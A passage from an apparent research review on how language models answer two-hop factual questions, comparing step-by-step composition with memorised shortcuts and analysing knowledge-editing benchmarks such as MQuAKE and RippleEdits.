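| Two-hop path adds | Direct path adds | Lead with both | Lead without two-hop path | Lead without direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

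In the first case, the answer depends on composition and the shortcut makes little difference. In the second, either path alone would be enough, so an experimenter who disabled only the two-hop path would still see "Austin" and might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't composed anything. In the third, the model needs both paths, so neither "composition" nor "shortcut" is the right label.

Real networks are more complicated than this example because paths interact and other parts of the network may compensate when one is disabled. But the example shows why a single yes-or-no experiment can't establish which route a model took. It also shows that a shortcut can be involved without determining the answer.

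### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

Several studies, including the circuit analysis behind the editing method CaKE, describe composition as sequential, with earlier layers finding the bridge entity and later layers finding the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge this account in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using two-, three- and four-hop MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly.

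For two-hop questions, the averages were similar to those of Biran and colleagues. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 5 and the final answer around layer 10. For four-hop questions, the order reversed in Llama 3 but not in GPT-J. In Llama 3, the final answer appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 4, and the first bridge entity appeared at the subject between layers 5 and 6.

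Because averages can hide variation, Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions in Llama 3. Among questions where Patchscopes found both the first bridge entity and the final answer, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. The two-hop figure, which matters most for the shortcut debate, comes from 258 questions and has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

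A model can't derive an answer from a bridge entity that it hasn't found yet, so an early answer suggests a more direct route. Liu and colleagues propose that the words of the question can bring later facts to mind before the model has worked through the earlier ones, rather like intuition. They describe the final probability as a sum over routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop) × P(answer | hop-by-hop) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

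This is another way of treating composition and shortcuts as a matter of degree. They did not estimate the share of each route, though.

Some of these early answers may not be real. Patchscopes sometimes produces random text from early-layer states, including the names of common countries and cities, and many MQuAKE answers are also common countries or cities. The bridge entity could also be present earlier than Patchscopes can detect it. Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs that were least similar to the questions. The reversal for four-hop questions remained, but the two entities then appeared less than a fifth of a layer apart.

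They also tested whether the early states affect the answer. They scrambled the subject's name with random noise and saved the resulting states. Then they ran the original question and replaced one state at a time with its scrambled version. In GPT-J, replacing early states near the end of the prompt lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject did. In Llama 3 8B, replacing states near the end of the prompt had much less effect than replacing states at the subject.

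Only the subject differed between the two runs, so the change in GPT-J must involve information about the subject. A guess from the wording alone would have stayed the same. The change fits a subject-answer shortcut, though the early states might also have carried information about the bridge entity. The results are also consistent with Ju and colleagues' claim that GPT-J uses shortcuts, and suggest that their conclusion may apply less to better models.

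The choice of questions probably matters too. Most of the MQuAKE pairs that Ju and colleagues checked appear together in Wikipedia, so a direct route was available for many of these questions. If early answers come from shortcuts, they should be more common for pairs that co-occur often. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to check.

### Why a changed answer can mislead

Changing a model's internal state can change its answer for reasons that have little to do with the route. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, which answer "Scar" to a two-hop riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from the first-hop question, which asks for the film's main character, into their processing of the riddle. The models then answered "Simba", the bridge entity.

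The same method made the answer start with the bridge entity in 26 of 32 tests across the three models, while changing 12 random neurons never did. But the copied activity came from a question whose answer is "Simba", so it could push any model towards that name, including one that had reached "Scar" by a direct link. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had been composing and that the change stopped them after the first hop.

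Some of the effect also came from simply disrupting the model's activity. Copying activity from an unrelated two-hop question typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead over the bridge entity, although these estimates are very uncertain. The Texas-to-California swap is more convincing because it produced a new answer, Sacramento, that only a working second hop would give.

Yavuz also tried every subset of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the bridge entity, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect. A group of neurons can therefore change an answer without being the only neurons involved. This adds to the doubts about identifying shortcuts from lists of "crucial" neurons.

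A different test would be to suppress intermediate ideas in general. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Anthropic researchers, moved toward this in July 2026 by introducing the Jacobian lens. This method estimates how an internal state would affect the words a model produces now or later, averaged over many texts. Unlike the logit lens, it corrects for how representations change between layers, so it can pick up ideas that the model is using but hasn't written down.

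With these ideas suppressed, models could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but they struggled with more complex internal reasoning. If a subject-answer shortcut is automatic, it should still work under suppression, while composition through a bridge entity should get worse. Running the test on two-hop questions with known co-occurrence counts would test this prediction.

Nobody appears to have measured how much each route contributes across a large set of questions. A study could repeat the Dallas swap on thousands of questions and record how often the model switches to the answer that fits the new bridge entity, how often it keeps the old answer, and how strong the intervention must be to change it. If shortcuts contribute, the answer should be harder to change for subjects that often appear with their answers in training text than for equally famous subjects that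 don't.

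## What in training leads to composition, and what to memorised pairs?

Suppose a training text covers 100,000 people, places and things and gives each 20 relations, such as a birthplace, an employer or a capital. It then contains 2 million single facts (100,000 × 20). If every bridge entity also has 20 relations, those facts combine into 40 million two-hop facts (100,000 × 20 × 20). A model that composes needs to store only the single facts, while one that memorises must also store 20 times as many two-hop facts.

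Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, turn counts like these into storage. Picking out one of N entities takes log₂ N bits, so with R relations per entity the totals are:

single facts: N × R × log₂ N bits

two-hop facts: N × R² × log₂ N bits

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found earlier that a well-trained model can store about 2 bits per parameter. The table applies that rate to the example. One row assumes every fact is stored twice, because standard networks seem to need a second copy of a fact to use it in either hop.

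| What the model stores | Number of facts | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single fact once | 2 million | 33 million | 17 million |
| Every single fact twice | 4 million | 66 million | 33 million |
| Every two-hop fact | 40 million | 664 million | 332 million |

A model with 8 billion parameters could hold this whole two-hop table in about 4% of its capacity, but the table covers only 100,000 entities. For 100 million entities, it would need more than 500 billion parameters. Real facts take somewhat less capacity than this because the links between them aren't random. For example, there are only about 200 countries, so an answer that depends on someone's country takes about 8 bits instead of 17.

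Some pairs also appear together in text far more often than others. In Ju and colleagues' counts, Twitter and the United States appear together constantly, while Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump never do, so a model has many chances to memorise the first pair and none to memorise the second. We should therefore expect a model to use memorised answers for pairs that text repeats and, if it has learned to compose, composition for the rest.

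### Memorising comes first

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a standard eight-layer network from scratch and watched it move from memorised pairs to composition. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random relations each, which gives 40,000 single facts. They labelled 95% of these facts "practised" and the other 5% "unpractised". The training data contained all 40,000 facts, but its two-hop examples combined only practised ones.

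After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned nearly all of its training examples, but it had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues kept training it on the same data for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on the new questions rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The number of facts each solution has to store offers an explanation. With 7.2 two-hop examples for every practised fact, a model that memorises has to store 273,600 two-hop facts and 40,000 single ones. A model that composes needs the 40,000 single facts in its lower layers and a second copy of at most 38,000 of them in its upper layers, about a quarter as much in total. Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the model's weights and so, in the long run, favours the solution that stores less.

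If this explanation is right, the model should learn to compose sooner when there are more two-hop examples per fact, and it did. With 18 examples per fact, it answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished learning the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no such difference. By the same arithmetic, composing saves nothing over memorising pairs when there is only one two-hop example per fact.

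The bridge entity was detectable in the model's middle layers throughout training, but at first it had very little effect on the answer. Wang, Yue and colleagues infer that the model was mostly using memorised composite facts at that stage. The upper layers began to use the bridge entity only later. Here too, finding the bridge entity inside the network early in training would have wrongly suggested that the model was using it to answer.

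Models need many more training questions to learn longer chains. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on 500 invented people with 20 relations each. About 20,000 training questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy on new two-hop questions, but three-hop questions took about 200,000 and four-hop questions about 2 million. The increase came mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the models learned four-hop questions from 20,000 training questions.

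### A fact needs practice as a second hop

The model that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained never learned to compose facts it had not practised composing, even after 2 million steps, although it knew each fact individually. Later experiments narrowed the problem to the second hop.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) removed certain facts from the second hop of every two-hop training example but kept them elsewhere in the training data. The model then failed two-hop questions that needed those facts as the second hop. The more often a fact had appeared as a second hop, the earlier in training the model could use it that way.

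In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated the two hops completely. They tested every combination of practised and unpractised facts, using data of the same size and ratio as in the grokking experiment. The table gives the results for a standard network and for a looped one that uses its layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
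| Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

Johnston and colleagues disagree about the second row. They trained models with up to 15 million parameters on invented people and held out seven different parts of the two-hop questions, such as certain people or facts. Their models could answer new combinations, but only if each fact had already appeared in the same position in another two-hop question. So the models needed practice on the first hop too. The reason for the difference is unclear, but many of these models were close to their storage limit, which may have left little room for anything beyond the training examples.

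The same limit appears with ordinary English sentences. In the experiment by Karmim and colleagues, two-hop accuracy reached 76% for invented people whose two-hop facts had appeared in the training text, but 1% to 2% for those who had appeared only in single facts. A Llama-style network gave almost the same results.

Missing knowledge explains little of this. In the condition that produced the 76%, the models recalled 82% of single facts about the second group. If they could combine what they recalled, they should have answered roughly two thirds of the two-hop questions about that group. Recall was much worse in some other conditions, falling to 37% in one, but even there the models should have answered about 14% of the two-hop questions.

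The wording of the practice text also affected accuracy. When the text gave the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend, accuracy for the first group was 54%, or 71% if the text was in a structured data format. When it always named the friend, accuracy was only 2%. A model that has just read the friend's name can predict the birthday from that name alone, so it does not need to compose the two facts or memorise the composite fact. Writers usually name the people they discuss, so much ordinary text that contains both facts may provide no practice at composing them.

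However, the 76% may come from memorised composite facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2% even for the first group, which suggests the models had not learned a reusable way of combining facts.

### Why knowing the fact isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to what each layer learns to do. For example, Balesni and colleagues' experiment includes an invented couple, Russ and Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. When a model learns Hay's birthplace as a single fact, its lower layers look up "Showing" and its upper layers only turn that into an output. When the model is asked where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers produce "Hay", and the upper layers have to look up the birthplace, which they have never done for Hay.

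Two tests support this account. For single facts, a linear rule predicted the last layer's state from the middle layer's almost perfectly, so the upper layers were doing very little. The rule worked much less well for two-hop questions. In the second test, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the unpractised facts, presented as internal states instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been failing, although the extra training included no two-hop examples.

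A looped network avoids the problem because it has no separate upper layers. The layers that learned where Hay was born run again after the first pass has produced "Hay". This works only if the network represents "Hay" in much the same way whether it inferred the name or read it. The similarity between these two representations was 0.81 in the looped network and about 0 in the standard network, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

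Looping also helped with text based on Wikidata, a public database of real facts. A looped GPT-style model got 79% of questions right when only the second fact was unpractised and 66% when both were. A Llama-style model scored 74% and 62%.

### Is looping a reliable fix?

Models often don't learn to combine facts about entities that had no two-hop examples in training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (November 2026) invented two separate groups of 500 entities and gave two-hop examples only for the first. A standard network, an ordinary looped network and an earlier looped design called DiscoLoop each answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about the second group correctly.

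Part of the reason is probably that the models had less practice. They saw two two-hop examples per fact in the first group, compared with 7.2 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The three networks also answered fewer than a third of new questions about the first group correctly. Zhang and Chen accept that a looped network can succeed with many more examples.

They also built a new looped design, Baton, which turns the network's prediction of the bridge entity back into the form of an input word before the second pass. Its accuracy depended on which words the network was trained to predict. Most small experiments train a network to predict only the answer to each question, while language models learn to predict every word. When Baton was trained to predict only the answer, two of its three versions reached 98% to 100% on the second group and stayed there. When it was trained to predict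 every word, one of those two versions never got above 1%. The other peaked at 78% on average and then declined, finishing between 14% and 86% depending on the run.

Training the network to predict every word can interfere with composition. After "the mother of Ann's", the next word is something like "birthplace", never the mother's name. Training therefore pushes the network to use that position to predict "birthplace", but composition requires it to identify the mother there. Zhang and Chen removed this one prediction from the training of the version that had failed. All four runs then reached at least 81%, although accuracy later fell again.

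This makes looping alone a weak explanation for GPT-6 Astra's ability to compose facts, even if the reports about its design are correct. It also raises doubt about earlier successes in small networks trained to predict only answers, since language models don't learn that way. But Yao and colleagues trained their models to predict every word, and those models still learned to combine practised facts almost perfectly.

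### Changing the data instead of the network

A standard network can learn to compose facts that appear in no two-hop training examples if the training data presents them differently. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, from October 2026, Davide and Leonardo Venuto repeated every fact in a second format, with a meaningless placeholder that put the fact's relation where the second relation falls in a two-hop question. After long training, the model answered new two-hop questions with complete accuracy, even about facts it had never seen in two-hop examples.

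They then removed parts of the method to see which were necessary:

- With only the unpractised facts in the new format, the model failed to compose them.
- With all the practised facts but only some of the unpractised ones in the new format, it partly succeeded in a small dataset of 200 entities and failed in a larger one.
- With both kinds of fact in the new format but no two-hop examples at all, it couldn't even compose the practised facts.

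The model seems to have to learn composition from some facts and then be trained on the others in a format that both sets share. The Venutos suggest that the shared format makes the model process both sets in the same way. Their data was artificial and had a fixed word order, so the placeholder trick probably has no direct equivalent in ordinary text. But well-known facts appear there in many positions and wordings, which might have a similar effect.

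### Invented facts in larger models

This helps explain why, in experiments by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B could not combine two invented facts learned separately, yet got about 20% of questions right when the second fact was real. The model knew only about 65% of those real facts when asked directly, so it combined closer to 30% of the pairs it could have combined.

A real fact, such as who created the programming language Scala, has probably served as a second hop somewhere in the original training text. The invented first fact has not served as a first hop, but Zhang and colleagues found that an unpractised first fact was not a major obstacle (second row of the table above). If this explanation is correct, models should usually fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one. For example, a model that knows a real person's spouse and then learns an invented fact about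 that spouse should struggle to connect the two. Balesni and colleagues didn't test this. The experiment would be useful, and it bears on knowledge edits, which also write new facts into a trained model.

The ratio of two-hop examples to single facts may have contributed to the model's failure to compose invented facts. Each demonstrated chain had two single facts and one two-hop fact. Memorising 450 two-hop answers takes about as much storage as keeping a second copy of 450 second-hop facts, so composing would not have saved storage. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may have been too low, but say nobody knows whether it is any higher in ordinary training text.

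They also tried two ways to encourage composition. First, they trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, so that the model would look them up in the right order. This didn't work, which suggests that the layers storing the second fact must also recognise the bridge entity in the form that the first hop produces. Balesni and colleagues propose much the same explanation. In their account, a model learns "Hay" as an output when it reads about Russ and as an input when it reads about Hay's birthplace, and the two forms may not match.

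Second, they rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

### What sharing a document teaches

Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions correctly when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues describe this as composing facts that the model has seen together, but it is at least as plausible that the model learned a direct link from "Russ" to "Showing", which such documents allow.

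The researchers put unrelated information between the two facts in some documents. Accuracy sometimes dropped, but the model still did better than chance. This doesn't rule out a memorised link between the two names, which can form despite some text between them. A better check would put several chains in each document and compare the right city, Showing, with the other cities there. A loose association with the document would favour all the cities about equally, while a model that had worked out who Russ's spouse was should favour Showing.

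Ordinary text has the same ambiguity. A biography of John Lennon is likely to mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model can learn both composition and the shortcut from it. Removing every such document would eliminate the shortcut, but it might also remove the examples a model needs to learn composition.

Keeping the subject and final answer in separate training examples may not always prevent a shortcut either. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu trained small networks on single facts only, and the networks failed every two-hop question. Lin and colleagues then added examples in which each bridge entity maps to itself, so that the input "Hay" gives the output "Hay". The networks could then answer two-hop questions, though no training example had contained both the subject and the final answer.

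They analysed how this happens in a very simple network, where each input word adds points to the possible answers:

1. "Hay" has to add points both to "Hay" (from the new examples) and to "Showing" (from the birthplace fact).
2. "Russ" has to add points to "Hay", because Hay is his spouse.
3. Training favours solutions that reuse patterns, so "Russ" takes on the whole pattern for "Hay", including the points for "Showing".
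4. In the two-hop question, the word for birthplace adds points to cities, and "Showing" wins.

The network has learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, without recalling Hay. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a similarly simplified setting, two-hop answers are impossible without the self-mapping examples.

This weakens the assumption behind tests like SOCRATES that a subject and an answer can't have a direct link if they never share a document. But the effect seems limited. Standard networks got nearly every question right when each subject had one possible first relation, but accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues raised the number to nine, as we'd expect if "Russ" adds points to every answer connected with him. The Venutos tried the same self-mapping examples, without any two-hop examples, in a setting with 20 relations per entity and got no composition. Real people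 and places have many relations, so this kind of shortcut probably doesn't affect most SOCRATES questions.

### Do larger models memorise more?

The storage count suggests that larger models could memorise more composite facts, since they have more room to store them. Karmim and colleagues cite work for the claim that scaling can worsen the compositionality gap by favouring memorisation. The current version of that work, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), supports a weaker claim.

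Wang, Tan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on collections of facts, leaving out some that could be deduced from the rest. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, the model should work out that A is C's grandfather. One collection came from a real database with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts. The models had to pick each missing answer from ten options.

After long training, medium-sized models did best on the missing facts, and larger models did worse even though they fitted the training facts better. At their best point in training, larger models could match the top result, and they got worse only if training went on too long. The decline looks like memorisation crowding out the rule, but it was not an unavoidable effect of size. The setting also encouraged overfitting, since 10,000 steps at 1,024 facts per step go through a collection of 310,116 facts about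 33 times.

In the paper, a model of the best size can reason over about 0.008 bits of information per parameter, compared with the 2 bits it can memorise. Wang, Tan and colleagues point out that the two figures measure different things, so the 250-fold gap is not a direct comparison of reasoning with memorising. The smaller figure measures how complicated it is to search the whole network of facts, not how much the model stores. The task also differs from a two-hop question, which names both relations, because here the model has to discover that "father of father" means "grandfather".

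Other experiments point in both directions:

- **Larger models memorise faster.** *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested how readily models extend new information along a hierarchy of categories. In the Pythia family, larger models memorised faster but generalised more slowly from the same amount of data. This comparison covers only the first 1,000 steps of additional training.
- **Very small models can get stuck memorising.** Johnston and colleagues trained some models on people with only four relations each and ten two-hop questions for every single-hop one. These models used up their capacity on two-hop answers and barely learned the single facts. They would have scored better by composing, but getting there meant first giving up answers they had already memorised.
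- **Composition can need a larger network.** In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a four-layer network that was large enough to generalise on an arithmetic task was too small to do so perfectly on two-hop questions.
- **Size may make little difference.** Wang, Yue and colleagues found that larger models learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern, including the failure on unpractised facts.

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to compose facts or memorises subject-answer pairs. A larger model can memorise more pairs, and heavy repetition of the same facts in training makes that more likely. But a model that is too small may lack the capacity to store the second copy of each fact that composition requires.

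### How far do small models speak for large ones?

Small experiments can show what can cause a failure, but they are much weaker evidence that large models must fail in the same way. Most of the networks above had a few million to a few hundred million parameters and learned random facts from templates. Leading models are trained on text that mentions the same people and places in many contexts, and the best ones now compose some natural facts that are unlikely to have appeared together in training.

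*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of general text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three others were born in the same years as them, and asked for one birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. This task was easier than recalling the facts from memory, because the prompt supplied them.

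Despite that result, ordinary training seems able to produce two-hop reasoning. The much larger DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models in *ImplicitHop* rarely failed at two hops when the prompt supplied the facts. The comparison doesn't show whether size, more data or later stages of training made the difference.

The larger models' ability is uneven too. On abstract graphs, the same three models could name a neighbour of the starting point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. Large models may therefore have learned to compose the kinds of relations they practised composing in training, such as those between people and places, without learning a general method. That would fit the small experiments' main finding, that composition depends on practice.

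## How often does an edited model give the old answer?

Ju and colleagues, who compared neurons to look for shortcuts, also ran the main study of how often edited models give the old answer. They edited GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. Even when the models had learned every new fact, in roughly a quarter to a third of cases they gave the old final answer at least once. Both models are now very old, and later papers tend to report only how often the answer is right.

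### How MQuAKE tests an edit

Ju and colleagues again took their questions from the 3,000 chains of facts in MQuAKE-CF-3K, a subset of the *MQuAKE* (2023) benchmark. *MQuAKE* tests whether changing one fact also changes the answers that depend on it. Most other studies also use this subset.

CF stands for counterfactual, because the new facts are false. This helps the test, since a model is unlikely to have read them anywhere. Here is one item in full:

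| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| First fact | The chief executive of Twitter is Jack Dorsey |
| Second fact, before the edit | Jack Dorsey is a citizen of the United States |
| Second fact, after the edit | Jack Dorsey is a citizen of Latvia |
| Two-hop question, version 1 | What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO? |
| Version 2 | From which country does Twitter's CEO hold citizenship? |
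| Version 3 | Which country's citizenship is held by the CEO of Twitter? |
| Old answer | United States |
| New answer | Latvia |

The tester edits the model, then asks the single-hop questions and all three versions of the two-hop question. The model passes if it gives the new answer to at least one version.

Ju and colleagues tested three editing methods. MEND trains a small second network that converts the usual training signal for a new fact into a change to the model's weights. ROME finds a layer that seems to store the fact and makes a small change to the weights there. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and spreads the change over several layers.

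All three editing methods usually teach the model the new fact, but the model often still gets questions that depend on that fact wrong. *MQuAKE* reports that GPT-J could answer 43.4% of the multi-hop questions before editing and only 7.6% after ROME edits.

### How the edits failed

Ju and colleagues sorted the failures into three groups. In the first, the model still got a single-hop question wrong, so the edit itself had failed. In the other two, it got all the single-hop questions right but the multi-hop question wrong, giving either the old answer or another wrong one.

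The table shows the percentage of cases in each group. A case counts as right, stale or another error if at least one of its three versions had that result. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out cases where a single edit failed.

| Model and editor | Right | Failed single edit | Stale | Other error | Stale, if all single edits worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 | 43.8 | 28 |
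| GPT-J, ROME | 8.9 | 39.9 | 14.6 | 47.9 | 24 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 9.0 | 33.4 | 19.2 | 51.5 | 29 |
| Llama 2, MEND | 20.0 | 43.6 | 21.0 | 39.0 | 37 |
| Llama 2, ROME | 12.2 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 58.5 | 32 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 12.6 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 53.7 | 32 |

After a successful edit, these models often repeated the old answer, but in every row they gave a different wrong answer about twice as often or more.

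Even the success rates may overstate how well editing works. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-J gives the "new" answer to 7.7% of MQuAKE-CF-3K items before any editing, presumably because some of its wrong guesses happen to match. If the same is true in Ju and colleagues' setup, ROME's 8.9% success rate is barely better than that of an unedited model.

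### Are 20% of the failures due to shortcuts?

Ju and colleagues attribute "approximately 20% of the failures" to shortcuts. The six figures in the "stale" column average 19.9%, but they are shares of all edited cases, including those where the model answered correctly. The columns also overlap, so each row adds up to between 111% and 124%. If a model answers one version correctly, gives the old answer to another and makes a different mistake on the third, the case counts as right, as stale and as another error.

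The paper also reports how many of the three versions had each result, so we can estimate the share of failures more closely by counting individual answers. Stale answers after successful single edits made up 13% to 19% of all wrong answers, depending on the model and editor. If we leave out the cases where a single edit failed, the range is 21% to 32%. The headline figure is therefore roughly right as a share of failures, although it measures something else.

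The more serious problem is that Ju and colleagues inferred a shortcut whenever the model gave the new single facts but still gave the old final answer, without looking inside the model to see how it reached that answer. The old fact may also survive an edit in a weakened form. In *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-J with ROME and found that stale answers were more common where the model still gave the old single fact a high score. The 20% is therefore best read as a rate of stale answers, whatever their cause.

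The wording of the question also affected whether a model gave the old answer. Of the cases that produced the old answer, fewer than half in Llama 2 and about 60% in GPT-J did so with all three wordings. Across both models, these made up 9.2% to 11.9% of all cases. They are the best candidates for a strong link between the subject and the old answer, since such a link shouldn't depend much on wording.

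### Stale answers and co-occurrence

If shortcuts cause stale answers, stale answers should be more common when the subject and the old answer often appear together in text. Ju and colleagues found this pattern using co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia. The average count was higher for cases with more stale versions, especially those where all three versions were stale.

The counts range from zero to over 40,000, so a few pairs like Twitter and the United States can distort an average. Comparing rates above and below a fixed cut-off is safer. Ju and colleagues report separate results for pairs that co-occur more than 10 times. Their percentages imply 1,053 such cases, so the rates for the other 1,947 can be calculated.

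| Model and editor | Stale, frequent pairs | Stale, other pairs | Right, frequent pairs | Right, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8% | 15.3% | 29.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2, MEND | 31.1% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 2, ROME | 32.1% | 19.8% | 17.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 29.3% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 9.9% |

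Edited models give the old answer 1.5 to 2 times as often for frequent subject-answer pairs as for less frequent ones, as the shortcut explanation predicts. But they also give the correct new answer 1.4 to 2.1 times as often for the frequent pairs. A link from the subject to the old answer should make the new answer less likely, so it can't easily explain both increases.

Ju and colleagues suggest that cases with shortcuts are easier to edit but also riskier. A simpler explanation is the subjects' fame, which may also have distorted the paper's neuron comparison. A model can't repeat an old answer that it couldn't give before the edit, and GPT-J couldn't answer more than half of the original questions. If it stores more facts about famous subjects, it will have more old answers to repeat, but also more of the facts it needs to reach the new answer.

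Common answers could add to the effect. "United States" and "English" appear in text with a great many subjects and are easy to predict from the wording of a question. Some of the old answers for frequent subject-answer pairs may therefore come from relation-answer shortcuts.

None of this rules out shortcuts. A fairer comparison would match pairs for fame and keep only questions the model answered correctly before the edit. Ju and colleagues did neither, so their correlation is weak evidence of shortcuts.

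### Changing the last fact is a different test

The clearest test of a shortcut changes the bridge entity and keeps the second fact the same. In the Twitter item, this would mean giving the company a different chief executive. The item instead keeps Jack Dorsey and changes his citizenship to Latvia, so the edit contains the final answer.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* that an edited object matches the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 items, or 62%. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024) counts 1,907 items that change more than one fact, including 487 of the 1,000 two-hop items. In those 487, both facts change.

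The old answer to the Twitter question could still come from a direct link between Twitter and the United States. But the model could also identify Dorsey correctly and then fail to use the new fact about him as a second hop. The training experiments make the second explanation quite likely, since standard networks often couldn't use a fact as a second hop unless they had been trained to do so.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested GPT-J on about 300 two-hop items of each kind, using PMET, a later editor similar to MEMIT. The model answered 64.3% of the items correctly when the edit changed the first fact, but only 2.9% when it changed the second.

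They also measured how often GPT-J gave the old answer across all 3,000 items. The table groups the items by where in the chain the edit falls. Items that change every fact are counted as having an edit at the start.

| Position of the edit | Items | Old answer, before editing | Old answer, after PMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,824 | 38.4% | 23.6% |
| Middle | 390 | 35.9% | 35.7% |
| End | 786 | 44.3% | 41.9% |
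| All | 3,000 | 39.6% | 30.0% |

Edits at the end of the chain hardly reduced the old answers. A benchmark with more of these edits will therefore produce a higher rate of old answers, even if the model relies on shortcuts no more than before. The 30.0% isn't directly comparable with Ju and colleagues' figures because it includes cases where the single edit failed. IFMET, the editor that Zhang and colleagues designed to address this problem, lowered the overall rate to 23.1%.

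Items with an edited final answer can also make an editor look better than it is. Some methods leave the model unchanged and add the new facts to the prompt. If one of those facts is that Dorsey is a citizen of Latvia, the model can answer "Latvia" without identifying who runs Twitter. One such method, RAE, got 95% of the 1,852 items right in Wu and colleagues' test and 79% of all 3,000, which implies about 53% on the remaining items. Those items may be harder for other reasons, but the difference suggests that MQuAKE's overall scores overstate how well such methods handle an edited bridge entity.

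### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits with six types of test. Two of the types are two-hop questions, which differ in whether the edited fact comes first or second. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the first type asks for the profession of Prince's sibling, and the second asks for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The other four types check, for example, whether the edit also applies to Prince's full name and whether it leaves his mother unchanged.

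Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only tests whose underlying facts the model got right before the edit, which avoids much of the ambiguity in Ju and colleagues' rates.

On GPT-2, ROME scored 37.9% when the edited fact came first and 37.7% when it came second. These scores don't show the huge difference that Zhang, Li and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, editors and edits, so the reason is unclear. RippleEdits also counts an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens, which may help the model on harder questions.

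Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME. GPT-2 gave the original answer in 27% of its failures, GPT-NeoX in 24% and LLaMA in 20.5%. In the rest, the models gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer, for example by calling the fact "a mystery".

These are true shares of failures, and they are close to the 21% to 32% calculated above from Ju and colleagues' results. But the sample covers all six types of test, and in two of them the original answer is correct, so a failure can't be a stale answer. Half of the edits add recent facts, some of which have no old answer. The share of stale answers among failed two-hop questions alone could be considerably higher.

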